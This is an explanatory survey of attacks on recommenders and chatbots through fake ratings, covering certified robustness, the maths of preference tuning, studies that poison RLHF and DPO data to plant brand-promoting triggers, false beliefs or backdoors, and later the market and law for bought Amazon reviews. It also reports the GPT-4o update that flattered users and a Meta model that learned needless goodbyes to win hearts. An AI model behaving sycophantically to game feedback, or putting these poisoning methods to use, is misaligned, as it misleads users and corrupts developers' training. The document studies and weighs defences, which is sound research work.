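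| Fake accounts | Alice's groups without a fake | Alice's groups with a fake | Votes for the toaster, at least | Votes for the kettle, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 11 |
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 19 | 25 | 30 |

The toaster is certain to win if there is only one fake account, whatever that account rates. The proof no longer rules out a win for the kettle if there are two, though a real attack might not achieve this.

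A real shop has too many possible groups of users to train a recommender on each one, so PORE trains on a random sample of groups and uses the results to estimate the vote shares. In Jia and colleagues' standard experiment on MovieLens 100K, PORE trained 100,000 recommenders, each on a group of 200 users. The chance that sampling error made the guarantee wrong for any of the 943 users was at most 0.1%.

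### How fast the guarantee shrinks

Jia and colleagues' theorem shows how many of Alice's ten recommendations PORE could possibly guarantee. Let G be the number of groups that include Alice after the attack, divided by the number before it. In the best case, all the groups without fakes split their votes equally among the r products that PORE is trying to protect. To remove one of these, the attacker has to lift 11 − r other products above it. The attacker's votes are too few for this only if r is less than 11/G. On MovieLens 100K, with groups of 200, this gives the following limits:

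| Fake accounts | Alice's groups that contain a fake | Most recommendations PORE could guarantee, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 8 |
| 2 | 38% | 6 |
| 3 | 51% | 5 |
| 5 | 69% | 3 |
| 10 | 91% | 1 |
| 11 | 93% | 0 |

The guarantee disappears at 11 fake accounts, or 1.2% of users. Real recommenders guarantee less than these limits, because their votes are spread over more products. PORE still clearly improves on earlier work. When Jia and colleagues adapted an existing method for certifying classifiers to a larger MovieLens dataset, a single fake account reduced its guarantee to zero.

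Smaller groups let the guarantee hold against more fake accounts, because each group is less likely to include one, but they also give each recommender less data to learn from. When nobody attacked, PORE's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary item-to-item recommender. On MovieLens 100K, people liked 33.3% of PORE's top ten recommendations and 33.1% of the ordinary system's. On MovieLens 1M, they liked 26.3% and 27.0%. However, this comparison used larger groups, with 300 users each on MovieLens 100K. By the same calculation, the guarantee for groups of that size disappears at seven fake accounts.

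A large shop could withstand more fake accounts in absolute terms. With a million customers and groups of 200, the theorem would allow some guarantee against up to about 12,000 of them. But each customer would belong to only one group in 5,000, so 100,000 recommenders would give each customer about 20 votes. Matching the number of votes per customer on MovieLens 100K would take about 100 million recommenders.

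The shop also needs clean data to calculate the guarantee, and it may not have any if attackers were already active. It could improve the guarantee by limiting how many products each account can rate. Jia and colleagues' proof allows every fake account to rate all 1,682 films, which a shop would easily notice.

Even a strong guarantee might not stop the kettle seller. If PORE guarantees that eight of Alice's ten recommendations will stay the same, the kettle could still take one of the other two places. The proof limits general damage to the recommendations, but a seller promoting one product needs only one place on each list. Jia and colleagues leave protection against promotion to future work, which would require a proof that limits how many real users could see the kettle.

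## Rating buttons that retrain language models, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot recommends a kettle by writing about it, and its choice of words depends on billions of numbers inside the model. It has no list of predicted product ratings that a fake five-star rating could raise. A seller can influence its words without any retraining, through the reviews it reads, but a thumbs-up affects other people's answers only if the developer trains the model on it. The change then reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who ask about kettles in quite different words.

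### How a vote becomes training data

The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For each pair, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

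−log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

A is the answer people preferred and B is the other one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before preference tuning. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the kettle seller gets a pair into the training data that ranks an answer recommending the mediocre kettle above one recommending a better kettle. Before training, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the first answer's probability and halves the second's, the bracket becomes log 4 ≈ 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so the pair keeps pushing the model almost as hard as before.

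The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the probability of the answer recommending the mediocre kettle fell from 1% to 0.5% while the other answer's fell from 20% to 2.5%, the loss would also be 0.63, even though the model would recommend the mediocre kettle half as often as before.

A rating button usually gives the developer one vote on one answer, with nothing to compare it to. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such votes, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which borrows from those two psychologists' theory of how people judge gains and losses. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss for each vote is

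λ₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a thumbs-up, and λ₂ × σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-down

Here r is log(π/π₀) for the answer, and z measures how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point. A thumbs-up makes an answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely, relative to that overall drift.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let a developer compensate when one kind of vote is rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers, which is useful to a company that gets few thumbs-ups. But if the company makes each thumbs-up count ten times as much, it also gives an attacker's fake ones ten times the weight.

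### What honest ratings did to two chatbots

Meta has trained a chatbot on the hearts that users add to messages from its Meta AI assistant (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, which gave each message with a heart about 110 times the weight of one without. People left hearts especially often when asking for recommendations and in a few other kinds of conversation.

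The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot and assigned real users to them at random, with at least a million prompts for each version. All three versions also learned from a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
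| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The most heavily tuned version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. This is a common problem when models learn from a proxy for what people want, and it arose here without an attacker. The 28% gain was also small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

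OpenAI had a more public failure. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

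OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. Meta's experiment is better evidence that ratings can change a chatbot's manner, because the versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

The trial before the GPT-4o release didn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If people tend to upvote flattery, their votes will favour a flattering model in a trial, just as they did in training. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

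In both cases, a very large number of people pushed the model in the same direction, which changed its tone across all kinds of conversation. A seller has far fewer votes but wants a much smaller change, such as a different answer when somebody asks about kettles.

### When the attacker writes the training pairs

Developers often train models on public collections of rated answers. Someone who can add to such a collection can write the question and both answers, and choose which answer wins. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this could make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. The six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and Shell.

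They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a collection of 349,000 pairs based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a collection of 44,000 about helpful answers. In attacks meant to produce favourable mentions of the target, some poisoned pairs ranked a favourable mention above an answer that people had rejected. Others ranked a favourable mention above an unfavourable one, or an unfavourable mention below a rejected answer that didn't name the target.

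The model under attack had 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In each of three rounds, it wrote 32 answers to every question, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the language model on those picks. This procedure greatly amplifies a small bias. If 5% of the model's answers praise Coca Cola, the chance that at least one of 32 does is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. If the reward model always picks such an answer when there is one, about 81% of the training answers from the first round would praise Coca Cola.

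The researchers counted an attack as successful if wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable attacks, at least 95% of the final answers contained the wanted mention. Unfavourable attacks were harder, and five of them ended with the wanted mention in at most 3% of answers.

The first tester would almost certainly notice if a model mentioned Coca Cola in nearly every answer. A real advertiser would want the brand to appear only where it fits, and Baumgärtner and colleagues left such a targeted attack to future research.

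Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, made the effect depend on a trigger, a short phrase at the end of the user's question. They altered 3% of a set of preference pairs so that answers to questions with the trigger named a target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, then trained 22 models with DPO. The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often a model named the target when the trigger was present.

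| Model | Tesla | Starbucks |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 77.4 | 72.1 |
| Median of all 22 models | 4.0 | 18.4 |

Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones, which makes the attack hard to notice but also nearly useless to a seller whose customers don't type the trigger. In tests on two models, three out-of-place trigger phrases raised mentions of Tesla by 85 to almost 100 points, while the trigger "please" raised them by only 3 to 7.

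Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data, r, and fitted a formula to the results. For Tesla on Llama 3, the share of answers naming the company was f, where

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

The formula implies that Tesla would appear in 0.06% of answers with no poisoned data, 0.25% with 1% poisoned data, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%. The researchers concluded that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. For this model, though, the formula implies that 1% would have little effect and that most of the increase would come between 3% and 5%.

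Later results with DPO have been mixed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used 10% of the pairs to teach models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that it often failed because DPO rewards the gap between two answers without directly making the poisoned answer likely, as in the example where the mediocre kettle's answer won the comparison while becoming rarer. The attack's aims and triggers differ too much from those in PoisonBench to show whether newer models are safer.

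*DPOison-VL* (2026) attacked models that take pictures as well as text, using 1% to 8% poisoned data. Compressing or altering the training pictures sometimes forced the attacker to use more poisoned data, but didn't reliably protect the model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can reverse the verdict on existing pairs but can't write new pairs. It notes that this is harder than poisoning numerical rewards, because a verdict affects the trained model less directly and less predictably.

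### When the attacker can only ask and vote

The kettle seller can't write a chatbot's answers, but can choose what to ask and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with this access, which is the same as any customer's.

The seller can upvote a recommendation for the kettle only if the model sometimes produces one. If the model already recommends the kettle nearly every time in reply to a certain prompt, an upvote has very little effect, because the answer can hardly become more likely. The seller therefore needs a prompt to which the model gives the wanted answer and the ordinary one roughly equally often.

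A model with only two possible answers shows why. If it gives the answer the seller wants with probability p, the seller can upvote that answer in a fraction p of attempts. In the simplest case, each upvote changes the model in proportion to 1 − p, so the average effect of an attempt is proportional to p × (1 − p).

| Probability of the wanted answer | Attempts per upvote | Effect of one upvote | Average effect per attempt |
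|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | About 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A model that is split between answers is thus 25 times as easy to train as one that almost always gives the same answer. Downvoting the ordinary answer has the same average effect as upvoting the seller's preferred one, so a seller who did both would double the influence of each attempt.

Suitable prompts easily made the models undecided. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, and the two smaller models that the researchers later trained did so 47% and 68% of the time. The attack's importance depends on whether what a model learns carries over to ordinary questions, where nobody is steering it.

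The researchers tested this with false claims about invented animals, false financial news, and code with a security flaw. They built training data that imitated the attacker's votes and mixed it with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The main results come from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| What the votes promoted | Method | Poisoned examples | Kind of question | Answers the attacker wanted |
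|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 51% or 65% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 11% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 81% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented animals or false news | KTO | 100 to 2,000 of 1,000 to 5,000 | Open-ended | Little or no change |
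| False claims, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time. The rate rose to 51% after training on the steered answers, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the ordinary question. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack. Average error was a similarly poor way to detect Lam and Riedl's fake users.

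On multiple-choice questions with two options, random guessing picks the false answer half the time. The 51% result therefore clearly shows that the attack removed the model's preference for the true answer, but not that the model learned the false one. The 65% result is better evidence that it did.

Most of the attacks on facts failed in the open-ended tests, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. When asked directly about an invented animal, the model went back to its earlier knowledge even when 40% of the training examples were poisoned. Getting the false claims into 16% of answers took 5,000 poisoned examples, half of all the data, and few attackers could supply that much of a company's feedback.

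DPO's result in the multiple-choice test was also far below KTO's. The paper calls the two "comparable", which is hard to accept. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether DPO's 11% is a total or an increase over the original 5%, but even a total of 16% would be about a quarter of KTO's best result. The attack can work with either method, but its effectiveness seems to depend heavily on which one the developer uses.

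Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack did better because the model had already learned the insecure setting and the attack only had to make it use that setting more often, while the other attacks had to override what it had learned. They didn't test product recommendations. If their explanation is right, a seller might find it fairly easy to make a chatbot favour one famous brand over another, but hard to make it recommend a product missing from its training data. That would reverse the pattern in collaborative filtering, where products with few ratings are the easiest to promote.

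Both trained models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards that companies keep private.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

A chatbot's popularity protects it if an attacker needs 10% of all votes, but not if two hundred votes are enough regardless of how many other people vote.

Hillel and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. They concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary votes on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect.

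Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough at any size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

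The same held when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 ordinary examples or 100,000.

These results don't transfer directly to votes about kettles. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger appeared only in the poisoned data, so no clean example contradicted it. Other people who ask a chatbot about kettles contradict the seller's votes when they upvote other kettles and downvote the seller's mediocre one. In the test with false headlines, the ordinary feedback came from a general collection, which probably contained very little about the same news.

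The effect of fake votes may therefore depend on how many there are compared with honest votes on the same subject, as it did in the one-number recommender. Varying only the number of honest votes about the target would settle the question for chatbots, but none of these experiments did that. PoisonBench can't settle it because it varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size collection, so the number and share of poisoned entries rose together.

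A company also doesn't have to train on every vote it receives. Suppose it collects ten million votes and trains on a random 100,000 of them. Only two or three of a seller's 250 fake votes would be in the sample. In this case, honest votes dilute the attack by keeping most fake ones out of the training data. Sampling protects less well if the company deliberately picks rare kinds of vote, as Meta did with hearts.

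Continued training on clean data may also help. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a poisoned model, the effect of the trigger slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### Limiting accounts and discarding steered votes

Hillel and colleagues described an attack that one user could carry out, but tested no defence against it. The obvious defence is to limit votes per account. If a developer used at most five votes from any account in each round of training, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 poisoned examples. At a dollar an account, that is only $40, so the limit helps mainly if accounts are hard to get, for example because they need a paid subscription or a long history. The limit would also discard most of the feedback from the most active honest users. A separate limit for each subject would discard less of it, since few honest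 people rate dozens of answers about kettles.

In this attack, the prompt has to contain or describe the answer the seller wants, because the model wouldn't otherwise give it. Developers could therefore also filter out votes on answers that mostly repeat the prompt. This would remove many honest votes, because people often ask chatbots to translate, shorten or correct text, but few of those votes would be about which product to buy. Sellers could respond by steering the model less openly, and it isn't known how much of the attack's effect would remain.

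Such a comparison wouldn't work on pairs that an attacker has written in full. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model base each poisoned answer on a genuine one, and they considered detection ineffective because the two were so similar. They suggest training the reward model and the chatbot on data from separate sources. When they let a clean reward model choose among a poisoned chatbot's answers, it rarely picked one with the mention the attacker wanted unless most of the answers contained it. They only simulated this defence and did not retrain the chatbot on the clean reward model's choices.

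Another option is to give user votes less weight in training. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4%. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which should stop the needless goodbyes. This would do less against the kettle seller, because two answers that recommend different kettles can be equally polite, clear and safe. The other scores would then do little to offset the fake votes.

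### Training methods that expect wrong votes

People press the wrong button, misread answers and disagree with each other, so researchers have designed versions of preference tuning that allow for some wrong votes. These methods typically assume that the errors are random, which isn't true of a coordinated attack.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 people like the kettle, and one person in ten presses the wrong button. The recorded share of thumbs-ups is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true figure, since (0.34 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 30%. If the seller adds 200 fake thumbs-ups, the recorded share rises to 45%, and the same correction gives 44%, because it adjusts for honest mistakes but not for fake votes.

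Fu and colleagues compared several training methods on Llama 2, using an attack that made answers worse when a trigger was present. The average damage was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a version designed for noisy votes. IPO, which limits how closely the model fits its training pairs, had the least damage at 22.7 points, but that is still about three-quarters of the damage with DPO. Poisoned models trained with IPO also differed more from clean ones when the trigger was absent, so part of the damage may have spread to ordinary answers.

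### Making honest votes the best strategy

Some voters are real people who exaggerate. Suppose five people rate a kettle, and the system uses the average. Four of them give it 2, 2, 2 and 3 stars, and the fifth thinks it deserves 3. If the fifth person votes honestly, the average is 2.4, but if they vote 5, it is 2.8, which is closer to the 3 they want. If the system uses the median, the middle value, the result is 2 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing. A rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting is called strategyproof.

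Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, meaning that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Even if only one of k people votes strategically, the resulting model can be substantially out of line with what people want. They also proved that a strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best possible model, which would make it useless with a thousand voters.

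They instead propose a method based on a cautious form of the median, under which a voter can gain only a little by misreporting. Its results approach the best possible as the numbers of voters and votes grow. The proof requires that the data cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough, which is doubtful for a product that few people have asked about.

A median fails once fake votes outnumber honest ones, as do the robust statistics that researchers tried on product ratings. A developer who used a median would still have to stop one seller from voting as twenty people.

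## Bought reviews, the law against them, and AI shopping assistants, 2022 to 2026

A seller can also pay real people for five-star reviews instead of using software to imitate customers. Each person buys the product through an account with a genuine history and reviews it, and the seller then refunds the price. The shop's "verified purchase" label on these reviews is accurate because the purchases took place.

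### How sellers buy reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, tracked this trade in private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers look for reviewers. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members, many of whom probably belonged to several groups, and about 568 new requests for reviews a day. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

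Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had already reviewed other products, and encouraged long reviews with photos. They usually told a reviewer what to search for instead of sending a link, so Amazon's log recorded a search, a click and a purchase as well as a rating. Most sellers refunded the price, tax and fees through PayPal after the five-star review appeared. For about 15% of products, they added a commission averaging $6.24.

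The seller's main cost is the product. Suppose the kettle sells for $30, costs $12 to make and ship, and the marketplace keeps $5 of each sale. The seller receives $25 from the reviewer's purchase and sends back $30 plus $3 for tax and fees, losing $8. With the $12 kettle included, each review costs $20. If a better kettle at the same price cost $20 to make and ship, each review would cost $28, so reviews are cheaper to buy for a badly made product.

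Reviews without a purchase cost far less. Some sellers of reviews advertise 100 for $180 (Global News, *True or false?*). Some product sellers instead approach people who have already bought the product. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, 10% of people who had shopped on Amazon in the year to July 2023 had found a card in a package offering them something for a five-star review (*One in 10 Amazon customers offered ‘bribes’ for positive reviews*).

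### What bought reviews did on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had research assistants pick posts from the Facebook groups, more or less at random, from October 2019 to June 2020. This gave them about 1,500 products whose sellers were certainly trying to buy reviews. They then tracked the reviews, sales rank and Amazon search position of each of these products and of 2,714 competing products.

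Few of the products were new or badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them in a group, and only 94 were in their first month on sale. After recruiting began, new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. The products also moved up in search results. Sales rose most for products with few reviews that had been on sale for less than four months, which fits the finding from early recommenders that such products are the easiest to promote.

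Sales might have risen anyway, because many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Seventy-four sellers started recruiting around then, and their products gained hardly any reviews. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had started at different times.

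Amazon ranks its best-selling product first, so a lower number is better. In an earlier version of the study, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) report that the rank number rose by about 22% for products caught in the deletion and fell by about 16% for the others. A kettle ranked 10,000th would move to about 12,200 without the reviews and 8,400 with them, which is 31% lower. The paper gives the reduction as 45.5%, but that is how much higher the rank number is without the reviews than with them. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% reduction is wide, from about 14% to 45%.

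The unlucky sellers all started their campaigns as the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States, when shopping habits changed suddenly. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected every product in the same week. They also repeated the analysis as if the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later, and the difference disappeared. These checks make the pandemic a less likely explanation.

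The sellers' profit is harder to estimate. Average sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. At a profit of $13 per kettle, four extra sales would bring in $52, which would cover only two of the $20 reviews in the example. Those four sales include the paid reviewers' own purchases but leave out the sales a product would have lost without the campaign.

Sales fell after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Part of that rise occurred because paid five-star reviews were no longer diluting the bad ones. But average ratings also ended up lower than before the campaigns, which the end of the dilution can't explain. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one star two months later. The sellers had apparently used the reviews to hide poor quality, rather than just to give good new products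 a start.

Amazon found many of the fakes and eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for competing products. However, half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The "verified purchase" label did not help tell the reviews apart, because it appeared on 98% of those Amazon deleted and 96% of those it kept. The products kept their better search positions for at least two months after recruiting ended, even though many of the reviews were gone.

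### Finding products that share reviewers

Paid reviewers write for many sellers, so products with bought reviews tend to have reviewers in common. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used this overlap to look for products with bought reviews instead of individual fake reviews. They linked two products if the same person had reviewed both.

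The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs among a product's linked products that are also linked to each other. Suppose the kettle shares reviewers with four other products, which form six pairs. If five of those pairs also share a reviewer, the kettle's coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. An ordinary toaster whose customers have little else in common might have a coefficient of 1/6.

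The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products from the Amazon study and tested them on the rest.

| Information used | Review buyers found | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, dates and similar facts | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% |
| Pictures | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were the best single source of information, but only slightly better than ratings and dates. Their main advantage is that they are harder to disguise. A paid reviewer can easily write differently, but a seller who wants reviewers with no links to other sellers has to find new people. The study may slightly overstate this advantage because all its review buyers came from the same Facebook groups, which makes shared reviewers more likely.

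None of the classifiers is accurate enough to justify punishing sellers automatically. If 1,000 of a shop's 10,000 products had bought reviews, the best classifier would find about 830 of them and wrongly flag about 1,070 others. He and colleagues suggest moving suspicious products down in search results instead of banning them, partly because a seller could buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned. A seller could still use the same trick to push a competitor down in search results, though this would do less harm than a ban.

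In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) extended this approach so that people outside a platform could use it. Using only public data, they recovered 92% of the recruited reviewers they had identified separately. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in the Facebook groups. In Amazon's reviews up to 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase belonged to a pattern that looked like organised recruiting. Some of those reviews may be genuine, since honest customers can also review a product during a campaign.

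### The UK's estimate of 11% to 15%

The Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) estimates that fake reviews made up 11% to 15% of the reviews of consumer electronics, home and kitchen products, and sports and outdoors products on popular British shopping sites. This is the most widely quoted figure for fake reviews.

The consultancy Alma Economics trained a classifier on He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's data and applied it to 2.1 million reviews from nine platforms. According to the UK government's full report, *Estimating the Impact and Prevalence of Fake Online Reviews*, the classifier labelled 11.1% to 12.9% of Amazon's reviews as fake, depending on the category, and 32.5% to 46.1% of reviews on the eight smaller platforms. The 15% is an average over all nine platforms, weighted by the number of reviews, and almost nine-tenths of the reviews came from Amazon.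 The Amazon reviews also ended in October 2018, more than four years before the figure was published in 2023.

The classifier's accuracy is a bigger problem. In its main test it was right more than 99.9% of the time, while He and colleagues achieved 82% to 86% with similar information from the same data. A likely reason is that Alma Economics divided the data by review. Reviews of the same product could then appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could do well by recognising the product. He and colleagues divided the data by product, which prevents this.

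If the classifier's true error rate was closer to theirs, the estimate means little. A classifier that wrongly flags 12% of honest products would report about 12% fake reviews on a site that had none. The training data also showed only which products had bought reviews, without marking which reviews were fake, so the classifier probably counted some honest reviews of those products as fake. The real share could be well below 11% or well above 15%.

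The same project included a better-founded experiment on shoppers. About 4,800 people in the UK each chose one of three similar products with the same price and 4.5-star rating. Some people saw fake reviews on one of the products, which the researchers had written. Well-written fakes made people 3.1% more likely to choose that product, or 9.2% if it cost more than £80. Obvious fakes made them 5.3% less likely to choose it. A notice that the site had taken steps against misleading reviews made no measurable difference. Because the ratings were equal, the experiment measured only the effect of the text, but fake reviews usually raise the rating too.

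### Who is liable

Fake reviews are illegal in all the largest online markets, but the laws differ in what they ask of the platform that publishes them.

| Law | Who is liable | What a review platform must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024 | Businesses that write, create, buy or sell fake reviews | No general duty to look for fakes | $53,088 per violation |
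| United Kingdom: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, consumer rules in force since April 2025 | Businesses that submit or commission fake reviews, or help others to | Take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher |
| European Union: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with review rules in force since May 2022 | Businesses that submit or commission fake reviews | Tell shoppers whether and how it checks that reviewers are real customers | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, for coordinated cross-border cases |
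| China: Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised version in force since October 2025, and E-Commerce Law | Businesses that promote themselves with false reviews, organise them for others or aim them at rivals | Let customers post reviews and not delete them without good reason | 2 million yuan for false promotion |

If the kettle seller hires a broker to find reviewers on a marketplace, the seller and the broker are liable under all four. The marketplace faces the greatest legal risk in the UK, where failing to take reasonable steps itself breaks the consumer rules. In the EU, a marketplace that claims its reviews come from real buyers must also take reasonable steps to check this.

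In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* is aimed at businesses that trade in reviews. It bans buying and selling fake reviews, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. The FTC explains that advertising agencies, review brokers, and individuals who sell fake reviews as a business can all be liable. A shopper who accepts one refund for a review is a much less likely target than the seller who paid it.

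The fine is large compared with the price of a review. If each fake review counted as a violation, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the maximum would add $53 to the expected cost of each review, more than the $20 in the kettle example. The fine only deters sellers whom the FTC can identify and make pay.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC started with warning letters, which it sent in December 2025 to ten companies that might have broken the rule, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The letters gave each company five business days to describe how it would comply, as the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) shows.

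Formal cases followed in 2026. The makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller, agreed to a proposed settlement. The FTC had accused them of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones, according to the National Law Review. In May the US government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home-repair company. Inside Privacy reports that they sought civil penalties. The FTC alleges that the company used fake reviews from employees and relatives.

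In two lawsuits in October 2026, the law the FTC used depended on whether it had identified who bought the reviews. It sued Digital Forensics, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, under the new rule, alleging that the company paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and to photograph its paperwork in different places. It also accused GovAssist, a passport service, of advertising fake reviews, but that complaint didn't identify who had created or bought them. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains that the FTC therefore relied on its older power against deceptive practices.

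The law is less clear for companies that make writing software. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI tools included one for generating customer reviews. It later reopened the case and cancelled its settlement with Rytr, a step DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare.

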